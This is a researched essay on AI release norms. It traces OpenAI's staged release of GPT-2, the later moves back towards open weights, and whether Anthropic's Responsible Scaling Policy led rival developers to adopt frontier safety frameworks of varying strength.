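OpenAI's restraint also gave some people a reason to build the model themselves. Leahy said the mystery around GPT-2 made reproducing it more exciting. The Grover team considered OpenAI's partnership programme but found the access too limited for their planned research, and the Brown students had hoped to study GPT-2 but could not get it from OpenAI. If the first developer withholds something useful, new competitors may set out to supply it.

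OpenAI might have reduced this problem by giving more researchers access, although each extra copy would have increased the risk of a leak. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board should decide who gets early access during a staged release. Researchers would then be less afraid of losing access for reporting something unflattering.

### Was GPT-2 dangerous enough to hold back?

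Many experts thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, a day after the announcement, that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively. They said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it for publicity. Others pointed out that GPT-2 used familiar methods and was only slightly ahead of earlier models on a standard test. An assistant professor at New York University predicted one person with enough computing power could reproduce it within a month or two.

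The prediction was a little optimistic, but the critics were right that replication would not take long. OpenAI also found no serious misuse, which partly supports them. However, it looked mainly at public forums, and for most of that time nobody could download the full model, so we cannot infer from its findings what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

OpenAI answered, in effect, that the staged release was practice for stronger models, an argument that did not depend on GPT-2 itself being very dangerous. In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong, but argued that AI researchers would eventually have to think carefully about what they published. The senior employee told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic. He thought researchers would not be ready in time if they waited until the danger was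 obvious before changing their habits.

Rehearsing caution with a fairly harmless model is worthwhile only if people then take real dangers more seriously, and it can have the opposite effect. Many researchers already suspected that companies talked about danger to advertise their own work. Clark, who later moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision in a 2024 essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). Clark compared it to investing, where you can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. By then, Willison noted, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for around $20.

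### From GPT-3 to Llama 2

OpenAI took a different approach with the next model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI did not publish the weights of any version. It put the model behind an interface in June 2020, so that customers could send it text and receive a reply while the model itself stayed on OpenAI's computers. Over the next three years, other developers moved back towards openness:

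| Date | Developer and model | Parameters | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | OpenAI, GPT-3 | 175 billion | Through an interface only |
| February 2022 | EleutherAI, GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | Open weights |
| May 2022 | Meta, OPT | 175 billion | Full model on request, for researchers |
| July 2022 | BigScience, BLOOM | 176 billion | Open weights, with a licence that bans certain uses |
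| February 2023 | Meta, LLaMA | 65 billion | On request, until the weights leaked |
| July 2023 | Meta, Llama 2 | 70 billion | Open weights, including for most commercial use |

The interface gave OpenAI far more control than staged release had. OpenAI could approve or reject an application, watch what customers did with the model and cut them off. Its rules prohibited political and adult uses, among others, and applications that posted on social media. In April 2021 OpenAI noticed that some players of a text-based adventure game were using GPT-3 to write sexual stories about children, and asked the game's makers to add a filter. But in 2020 a student at Berkeley spent two weeks posting self-help articles written by GPT-3, one of which reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News, and he stopped by choice, without OpenAI stepping in.

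This control lasted because GPT-3 was expensive to copy. Shevlane found no open model of its size almost two years after OpenAI trained it. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, came closest. The free computing it got from Google was no longer enough, so it made a deal with CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company. CoreWeave bought chips partly on the group's advice and let it train a model on them, but a worldwide chip shortage slowed the work. OpenAI's decision to withhold the weights mattered, but the cost of computing did more than any norm to keep others from publishing an equivalent.

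Leahy was one of EleutherAI's leaders. Two years after refusing to publish his copy of GPT-2, he still worried about advanced AI, but he now believed that researchers needed an open version of GPT-3 so that they could understand such models before more dangerous ones arrived.

Meta and BigScience, an international research collaboration, also justified their releases as a response to secrecy. Meta's researchers complained that restricted access was making it harder to study problems such as bias and toxic language. BigScience said it wanted more than a few companies to have full access to large models. OpenAI's example had clearly influenced both groups to publish more.

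Meta nonetheless showed some restraint at first. It vetted the researchers who asked for its largest OPT model, and did the same in February 2023 with LLaMA, whose weights leaked about a week later. In July it stopped vetting and let almost anyone download Llama 2. Stability AI had a similar leak in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the company began with a hosted version and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. BLOOM's licence relied on users to obey it.

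Even developers that withheld their models usually described how they had built them. EleutherAI took many of its training settings from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which saved it an expensive search for good ones. A company that wanted above all to stop others from building a dangerous system would have kept its methods secret too. But publishing them made results easier to check and helped attract researchers.

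### Was later secrecy caution or commerce?

It is often impossible to tell whether a developer restricts access to a model to prevent misuse or to make money, because the same interface can serve both purposes. OpenAI's interface began as an internal research tool. Staff then realised it might be good enough to sell, and the senior employee said that the company's agreement with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019, gave it some incentive to make money. OpenAI also delayed its GPT-3 paper by some months out of concern about the race towards more general AI, though the same employee thought the delay was too short to matter much.

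OpenAI's rules on how customers could use GPT-3 were a real constraint, since they turned away some people who would have paid. AI21 and the Canadian company Cohere copied them, selling access to similar models in the same way and under very similar guidelines. Shevlane noticed that many mentions of AI21 in the company's own terms linked to OpenAI's charter, so AI21 had evidently drawn on OpenAI's text. But these companies also had good commercial reasons to follow OpenAI, which had shown them how to make money from a language model without giving it away.

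Google offers better evidence of caution. It described LaMDA, a conversational model, in January 2022 but neither released it to the public nor sold access to it. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, said that ethical concerns were the most important reason, that managers were sincerely worried about misuse and that Google hesitated to put such models even into its own products. That restraint became a competitive disadvantage after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a few months Google had released Bard, a chatbot originally built on LaMDA, but it still protected its product by not publishing the model's weights.

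OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training details, the kind of information OpenAI had published about GPT-2 and GPT-3. The report cited both competition and safety as reasons. Secrecy about the best models had by then become normal at several leading companies, but this is weak evidence that they were following the example of GPT-2's staged release, because each now had a valuable product to protect.

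The original practice of publishing the weights of weaker versions before the full model did not last, even at OpenAI. The company released CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, in stages in 2021, but by then it was selling its main language models through the interface. *Staged release*, a post on the practices of leading AI laboratories, observes that the term has become vaguer since GPT-2. For a model that customers can use only through an interface, it can mean starting with a small group of users, or leaving out features such as the ability to train the model further. Developers used this looser form again in 2026, when they restricted access to models that were good at hacking.

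## Did Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy cause rivals to write their own?

By the simplest measure, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) did far better than OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, which attracted a handful of followers and lost most of them within a year. No other developer had published a frontier safety framework when Anthropic released the RSP on 19 September 2023. By December 2025, twelve developers had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was called ARC Evals in 2023. It advised Anthropic on the RSP, so it may deserve some of the credit.

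### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The RSP committed Anthropic to having certain protections in place if a model could do certain dangerous things. It covered only catastrophes that a model directly caused, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms.

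| Level | Which models | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Those that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Those with early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet useful in practice | Basic security, rules for users, training the model to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Those that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy themselves | Security that most criminals could not defeat; no release until expert testers fail to get dangerous help |
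| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Anthropic would define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model |

Anthropic promised to pause training if its security was not good enough for the next level, and to delay release if its protections against misuse were not ready. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

To keep these promises, Anthropic had to notice during training that a model was becoming dangerous. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in methods. It aimed to set its warning signs at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and to test for them every three months and whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the warning signs should appear at 100. If a test at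 99 units found nothing, the next would come by 396, which would still leave time to stop.

The policy required little change from Anthropic at first. The company classified Claude 2, then its latest model, as ASL-2 and told customers that nothing would change for them. The ASL-2 protections overlapped heavily with promises that Anthropic and other companies had made to the White House in July. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to be a difficult constraint, but only in "the next year or two".

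In a footnote, Anthropic also rejected a version of the argument that someone else would do it anyway. When it assigned a model to a level, it would ignore any danger that other companies' language models had already created, because the danger from those models did not make it acceptable for Claude to be dangerous too. It would loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

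### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anthropic, OpenAI and others make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| Early September 2023 | The UK government begins formal talks with AI companies before its AI safety summit |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the RSP |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals publishes a general proposal for such policies |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI announces a Preparedness team and a planned policy |
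| 27 October 2023 | Six companies publish safety policies at the UK government's request |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| Later in May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul |
| Early 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and others publish frameworks |

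The companies at Seoul each promised to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks, and four more companies joined them later. METR counts twelve companies with such frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes all twelve frameworks as following the Seoul summit, which slightly overstates the summit's role, since three came before it. The other nine came afterwards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced more than half of the total in 2025 alone.

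METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, also lists eight companies that signed but had not published a comparable framework. They were 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, along with IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had written about AI that runs on its devices. These eight and the twelve companies with frameworks account for all twenty signatories, so every developer with a framework had also made the promise to governments, although three had written theirs before making it.

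### Anthropic's verdict on its own policy

When Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, it compared the results with its original hopes. It had wanted the policy to make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and to encourage similar policies elsewhere. It had also hoped that capability thresholds would build agreement about when AI becomes dangerous, and that governments would by then be ready to help with protections no company could manage alone.

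Anthropic concluded that the policy had worked inside the company, where staff built better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons to meet ASL-3. It also credited the RSP with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", and observed that some companies had added similar filters for biological weapons. In its view, the principles behind these voluntary policies later informed laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

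Anthropic was less satisfied with the effect on opinion. It had expected that when a model reached a threshold, there would be evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models entered the grey zone that Karnofsky describes, where the risk of biological misuse is neither clearly low nor clearly high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. Anthropic also found that governments had acted slowly and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

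Anthropic was judging its own work. The successes it reported make it look good, and the failures helped justify the looser commitments it announced that day. Its evidence that the RSP influenced rivals is also weak, because it is mainly that their frameworks came later. OpenAI's framework appeared three months after the RSP, but Google DeepMind's took eight, and other people were asking for such frameworks in the meantime.

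### Who had the idea first

In 2023, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "originating and spearheading" this kind of policy, and it never claimed to have invented the idea. In the RSP, it said it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework ARC Evals was developing with the researcher Paul Christiano, and of policy proposals emerging in the UK, the EU and the US. That October, LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), a page on a forum where many AI safety researchers write, also credited ARC Evals with proposing such policies and Anthropic with implementing a version.

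OpenAI also credits the evaluator. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) recognised other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies. OpenAI presumably had Anthropic in mind, since Anthropic had published a policy under that name, but the link leads to ARC Evals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, says its approach drew on the proposal "first introduced by METR". These acknowledgements may understate a close competitor's influence, but they agree with Anthropic's own account of where the idea came from.

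### What the British government asked for

The UK government was pressing the same companies for similar documents. The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) dates the start of formal engagement to early September, before the RSP came out. That month Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, asked leading companies to set out their safety policies. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas the request covered, starting with "responsible capability scaling".

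Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their answers on 27 October. The government released its own recommendations the same day, as it announced in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. It wanted companies to decide in advance which risks they would monitor, whom they would notify, and at what level of dangerous capability they would slow down or pause.

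That is close to a summary of the RSP, and the name is nearly the same. The government also wrote that several companies were already putting the idea into practice, so officials probably took it from ARC Evals, Anthropic or both. Anthropic was pleased, and in its response to the government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

The British government's request influenced how companies presented their work. Microsoft organised its answer under the government's nine headings, as it explained in *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023). Google DeepMind introduced its framework the following May. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that it "follows the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", which was the British government's term, and did not mention Anthropic. The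 timing also suggests that governments mattered, because the company was due to discuss the framework in Seoul the following week, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*.

### What OpenAI was already doing

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, five weeks after the RSP. The team would track and guard against catastrophic risks and write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". OpenAI linked this work to the commitments it had made in July and to the British summit. In December, Mądry (2023) told a US Senate forum in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* that much of the company's understanding came from iterative deployment, which means releasing models gradually and learning from how people use them. This resembles the earlier reasoning behind GPT-2's staged release.

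OpenAI had probably started planning its team before it saw the RSP, since five weeks is rather short for planning a team and choosing its leader. Whether the RSP prompted OpenAI's planned policy is harder to judge. OpenAI abbreviated the policy's name to RDP, one letter away from Anthropic's RSP, but that may be a coincidence. By December it had changed the name.

Staff who changed employers could plausibly also have carried the idea between companies, though there is little evidence that they did. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the two companies probably shared some ways of thinking long before 2023. But when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their frameworks, they credited outside experts, their own research or promises to governments, and none mentioned a recruit.

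### What rivals borrowed from the text

The strongest sign of copying in the early frameworks is the similarity between Google DeepMind's testing schedule and Anthropic's. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that in the first version DeepMind planned to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training, with a safety buffer of at least six times. Anthropic had already used effective compute as its unit, with the same three-month interval and the same buffer.

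Google DeepMind could have got these from ARC Evals, but it is unlikely to have arrived at all three independently. It did not copy the fourfold gap between tests, and its sixfold gap makes an important difference. In the earlier example, if a test at 99 units found nothing, the next would come at 594, just before the model became dangerous at 600.

OpenAI borrowed the if-then idea but organised it differently. It scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if every score was medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing it only if every score was high or below. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* points out that both OpenAI's scores and Google DeepMind's thresholds apply to individual capabilities, whereas Anthropic's levels apply more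 broadly to the model.

OpenAI acknowledged Anthropic most clearly in April 2025, when it wrote in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its adoption of Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". These reports set out what a model can do and whether its protections are good enough. In the next footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's framework, then a few months old, with informing its criteria for choosing which risks to track. By this time, companies were borrowing from one another. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* links to the British government's paper, METR, Anthropic's RSP and OpenAI's framework.

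Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP. Passages that METR has collected suggest that later companies relied at least as much on Anthropic's other rivals. Microsoft rates risks as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI does. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" is close to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, is concerned about a model helping someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, which resembles OpenAI's 2023 example of someone who had taken an introductory undergraduate biology course.

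No rival called its document a Responsible Scaling Policy. Nine of the eleven rivals chose the word "framework", which OpenAI and Google DeepMind used in their titles and governments used at the Seoul summit.

### How much the example explains

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon offer the best test of what the RSP could achieve by itself. All three almost certainly knew about it, because the British government published their safety policies alongside Anthropic's in October 2023, but none of them had a framework until early 2025. In the meantime, they had promised governments that they would write one, and the next summit in the series took place in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI prepared a progress report for that summit, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025).

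The Seoul promise cannot be the whole explanation. Companies that already intended to write a framework would have been more willing to sign, and 40% of the signatories had not produced one when METR compiled its index. Inflection had even published a safety policy before the 2023 summit, as a minister told the UK Parliament, but never followed it with a framework that METR counts. The promise also made little difference to the companies that had moved early. OpenAI described the Seoul commitments as in line with steps it had already taken.

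Governments and companies were also responding to the same events. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says safety was "top of mind" for many policymakers and developers in 2023, after ChatGPT's success. OpenAI was calling for the government to license powerful models, and the EU was rushing to change its AI Act to cover them. In that climate, the leading companies would probably have published something about catastrophic risks no matter who went first.

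Without Anthropic's policy, rivals might not have published if-then policies. ARC Evals would have promoted the idea anyway, but rivals could more easily have dismissed a small non-profit's proposal as impractical than a policy that a competitor's board had approved. Anthropic also published a complete policy, with safety levels and a testing schedule, in time for the British government to recommend the approach less than six weeks later. The policy probably influenced the content of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, and may have brought them forward by some months.

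Government pressure better explains why companies wrote the nine frameworks that came after Seoul at all. Anthropic influenced those companies mostly indirectly, through what governments had learned to ask for and what OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written.

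## Do the rivals' frameworks contain real constraints?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI could have published frameworks like Anthropic's without promising much, because a company's own executives usually decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's and OpenAI's firmest rules concern biological weapons. On other dangers, the two companies have mostly promised to study and report on the risk, or to stop in circumstances they define themselves.

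### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI last rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a separate legal document, repeats the main thresholds for biological weapons and hacking. It also covers manipulation and loss of human control, though OpenAI's approach to both is still largely exploratory.

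The table compares Anthropic's policy with the Preparedness Framework. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outsiders that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, and the Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by AI systems that people rely on; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; hacking; AI that improves itself. Five more under study, including nuclear weapons |
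| Thresholds | Descriptions, with some numbers for automated AI research | Descriptions, with some numbers for self-improvement |
| What they trigger | Filters and security for weapons; mainly monitoring, reports and research for the rest | Safeguards before release at the "High" level; a halt to development at "Critical" until OpenAI has set standards for safeguards |
| Internal use | Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model adds significant risk of sabotage or automated research | Rules apply to large-scale internal use of models with High hacking ability, and to all Critical models |
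| Who decides on release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group |
| Who can overrule them | Board and Trust must approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks from other companies' models | Board may reverse any decision |
| Outside review | Compulsory for a heavily redacted report on an extremely capable model, or if the Trust asks; yearly check on procedures | If OpenAI thinks it warranted and suitable testers are available |
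| Changing the text | Board approves, after consulting the Trust; Anthropic publishes the changes by the day they take effect | Advisory group recommends; chief executive or delegate decides |

Anthropic's framework has no threshold for hacking. In the February 2026 rewrite, the company removed its references to hacking and to nuclear and radiological weapons, and Williams and Freund note that it gave no explanation. Before then, it had been assessing hacking ability but had never made it a formal category. Anthropic has still restricted access to models that are good at hacking, so a company can show restraint that its framework does not require.

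Neither company gives anyone outside management a routine veto. OpenAI's executives appoint the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and OpenAI says they can make decisions without it. OpenAI's board may intervene afterwards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally tell the board and the Trust their decisions. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could require board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability, which they thought would be a relatively small burden.

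Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI on outside review, but its commitment is limited. Outside review is automatic only if a model is advanced enough to automate AI research *and* Anthropic has cut so much from the public report that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment publicly, but they cannot stop a release. When Williams and Freund complained that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", the Trust had no power to demand a review. Anthropic gave it that power in April 2026, along with the right to approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company.

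### How much do the thresholds pin down?

For known biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI asks whether a model could give people with a similar background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to create a known threat. OpenAI's threshold appears slightly wider, because the person only has to be able to make the weapon, not use it. Neither company specifies how much help is significant or meaningful.

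OpenAI compares the model with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. To see why the date matters, suppose that in an invented test, novices complete 10% of the steps with 2021 tools, 30% with last year's chatbots and 35% with a new model. The new model adds 25 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 5 over last year's chatbots. A company that used the previous year's chatbots as its baseline could call the increase negligible every year while the total danger kept growing. Anthropic sets no date for known weapons. For new ones, it compares the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

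OpenAI also sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance, but a model that scores above the mark has not necessarily reached the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for more research, and makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgment on all the evidence.

Both companies set numerical thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold applies if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. For example, if computing power and better methods together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would give two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical level applies if AI has become a superhuman researcher, or if it lets the company produce each new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took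 in 2024, for several months running.

Anthropic would therefore probably reach its threshold at a slower pace of progress than OpenAI would, but it would then have to do less. Anthropic would have to log and analyse its internal AI development, pursue ambitious security research and submit its risk reports to an outside reviewer. OpenAI would have to halt further development, but only until it had specified what adequate safeguards looked like, so OpenAI would set the conditions for its own restart.

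### How outside reviewers graded the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer edition uses 37 indicators in six areas. Four of them concern safety frameworks: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does to reduce them and who is responsible.

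The institute gathered evidence until 3 June from public documents and a questionnaire, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven specialists in AI research and governance then graded each area from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades. The graders judged companies against an absolute standard instead of ranking them, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

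No company earned more than a B− for its framework. The remarks below are the reviewers' judgments of these five companies, and the overall score uses a scale where an A is 4.0.

| Company | Framework grade | Overall score | What reviewers credited | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | 2.66 | Comparatively detailed framework; commitment to third-party audits | Numerical thresholds tied to risk |
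| OpenAI | C+ | 2.28 | Comparatively broad risk assessment; strong external testing | An end to executives' power to override the advisory group; measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | New coverage of manipulation, misaligned models and internal use | Clear authority to halt a release; an executive risk officer; independent audit |
| Meta | C− | 1.32 | More detail on how it identifies risks and how harm could occur | Measurable thresholds; a way to audit the framework |
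| xAI | D | 0.65 | None listed | Broader testing; a link between thresholds and release decisions |

Alibaba and Z.ai each received a D−, while DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The institute found that none of the three Chinese companies had published a framework and attributed their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. xAI has published one but scored only one step above Alibaba and Z.ai, so if the reviewers are right, its framework adds very little.

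These grades are the opinions of seven people, not precise measurements. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed or whether different weights would have changed the order. At least one reviewer, David Krueger, campaigns for a pause in AI development, and a panel more sympathetic to the companies might have given them all higher grades. xAI did not answer the questionnaire, so it may have missed some credit for practices it does not publicise. The grades also came too early to reflect Anthropic's July revision or the changes OpenAI announced from August.

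The criticisms are more useful than the letters because readers can check some of them. OpenAI's own text confirms that its executives can override the advisory group. Critics also complain that companies describe dangerous abilities without quantifying them, and the wording of the biological thresholds supports this.

### One model, five companies

Suppose a company has trained a model that gives people with some scientific training substantial help towards making a known biological weapon. Strong safeguards would use computing power and annoy some biologists who have legitimate questions. How much would the company's framework require it to do?

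Anthropic would have to apply protections at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025. These include software that screens requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways past the filters, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic may replace individual measures with equally robust ones, but it judges their robustness itself. If the new model is significantly more capable than models it has already analysed, it must also publish an analysis of the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would then decide whether to go ahead. The outcome is less certain if the filters are not ready in time. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even these commitments.

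**OpenAI** would run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. If the group judged that the model had reached the High level, staff would prepare a second report on safeguards. They could argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch misuse before it caused unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people would have access. OpenAI promises not to release the model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That is a clearer limit on release than Anthropic's, but the chief executive decides what is sufficient and may accept whatever risk remains.

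OpenAI's rule also leaves a gap in how it covers internal use. A model with a High biological rating needs stronger security during development, but it needs safeguards against misuse only before outside release. An employee could therefore use a version without those safeguards.

Google DeepMind staff would have no measurable cut-off to settle a disagreement over whether the model had reached one of the company's Critical Capability Levels. The Future of Life Institute also found it unclear which internal body could stop the release if executives wanted to proceed.

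Meta has described in more detail than before how someone might use a model to cause serious harm, which should help its staff recognise the danger. Deciding whether a model had crossed the line would again take judgment, and without an auditor, outsiders would have to trust Meta's.

xAI could conclude that the model had crossed its threshold and release it anyway. The institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting that conclusion to the release decision and called the thresholds effectively non-binding.

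The test results might well be ambiguous. Like Anthropic in May 2025, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. In its legal framework, OpenAI describes this as something it has done "out of an abundance of caution", which is not a promise to do it every time.

The biological rule is a real constraint for Anthropic and OpenAI. Without it, they could save money and turn away fewer customers. Executives have a lot of freedom to decide how strong the safeguards must be, but neither company could easily release a model covered by the rule with no safeguards and claim to have followed its own policy.

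### The case for flexible wording

Anthropic began with more exact rules and abandoned several after trying to follow them. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold safety buffer from its original policy, arguing that the science of testing models was not mature enough to show how large a buffer should be. It also began allowing six months between major rounds of testing instead of three, because the shorter interval had forced teams to spend time testing when they could have been improving their methods. Anthropic stopped committing to particular tests in advance as well, because a fixed test can miss a new danger or be stricter than the danger requires.

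Anthropic also found some thresholds hard to defend. It decided that the level of self-copying ability it had first chosen as a threshold did not justify stronger protections, and changed the rule so that a model reaching that level would undergo further testing instead.

The threshold for automated research has been even more troublesome. Anthropic revised it in April and July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but progress from other sources slowed, so the overall pace did not rise. Its reason was that there would be no strong reason to expect an acceleration. That is a reasonable reading of a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but it means AI could be doing most of the research before the threshold applied.

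Exact thresholds can also discourage honesty. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that a company has an incentive not to declare that it has reached a threshold if reaching it brings very costly safeguards or a pause. A company may describe the danger more frankly under a vaguer rule with milder consequences.

Critics reply that a rule does little to bind a company that interprets it and can rewrite it. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the clearer structure of the 2025 version, but objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't set a required level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The appendix gives many examples of safeguards, but OpenAI warns readers not to treat them as a checklist.

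In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz complains instead that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific dangers the company has named and can measure, so a model that is dangerous in an unexpected way might fall outside it. A company could address this complaint and also meet the Future of Life Institute's call for more measurable thresholds, though the two seem to conflict. It could use numbers for the dangers it understands and keep a general duty to hold back a model for other reasons.

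Anthropic's change to its security rules shows how easily a company can amend its own framework. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stronger protections, it narrowed the accompanying security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that biological misuse at scale was more likely to come from many users getting past the filters than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made it just when the standard was about to become a burden, and the change didn't require any outsider's approval.

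Testing is still immature, which is a good reason to avoid false precision but doesn't explain why a chief executive should have the final word. When a rule has to be vague, it matters more who applies it. Anthropic largely accepts this. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether a developer's argument for safety is adequate, but that no well-established organisations yet exist to review its reports. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to use them.

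### What spread, and who went further

The most widely adopted parts of the frameworks are those that leave a company the most discretion. Like Anthropic, the rivals describe dangerous abilities mainly in words, and OpenAI also lets its chief executive make the final decision on a release. The reviewers asked the four highest-scoring companies for measurable thresholds and found that the frameworks sometimes lacked independent audits and clear lines of authority.

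Anthropic's more demanding forms of openness have spread less. The company promises to report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including its reasons for continuing to develop and release them. When Williams and Freund reviewed the policy in early 2026, no other leading company explained such decisions in a structured way. Anthropic must also give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits on very sensitive information.

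In other respects, rivals' frameworks go further than Anthropic's. OpenAI has formal thresholds for hacking, and its framework still requires it to halt development at the Critical level, subject to a clause about competitors. Google DeepMind's framework covers manipulation, for which Anthropic sets no threshold.

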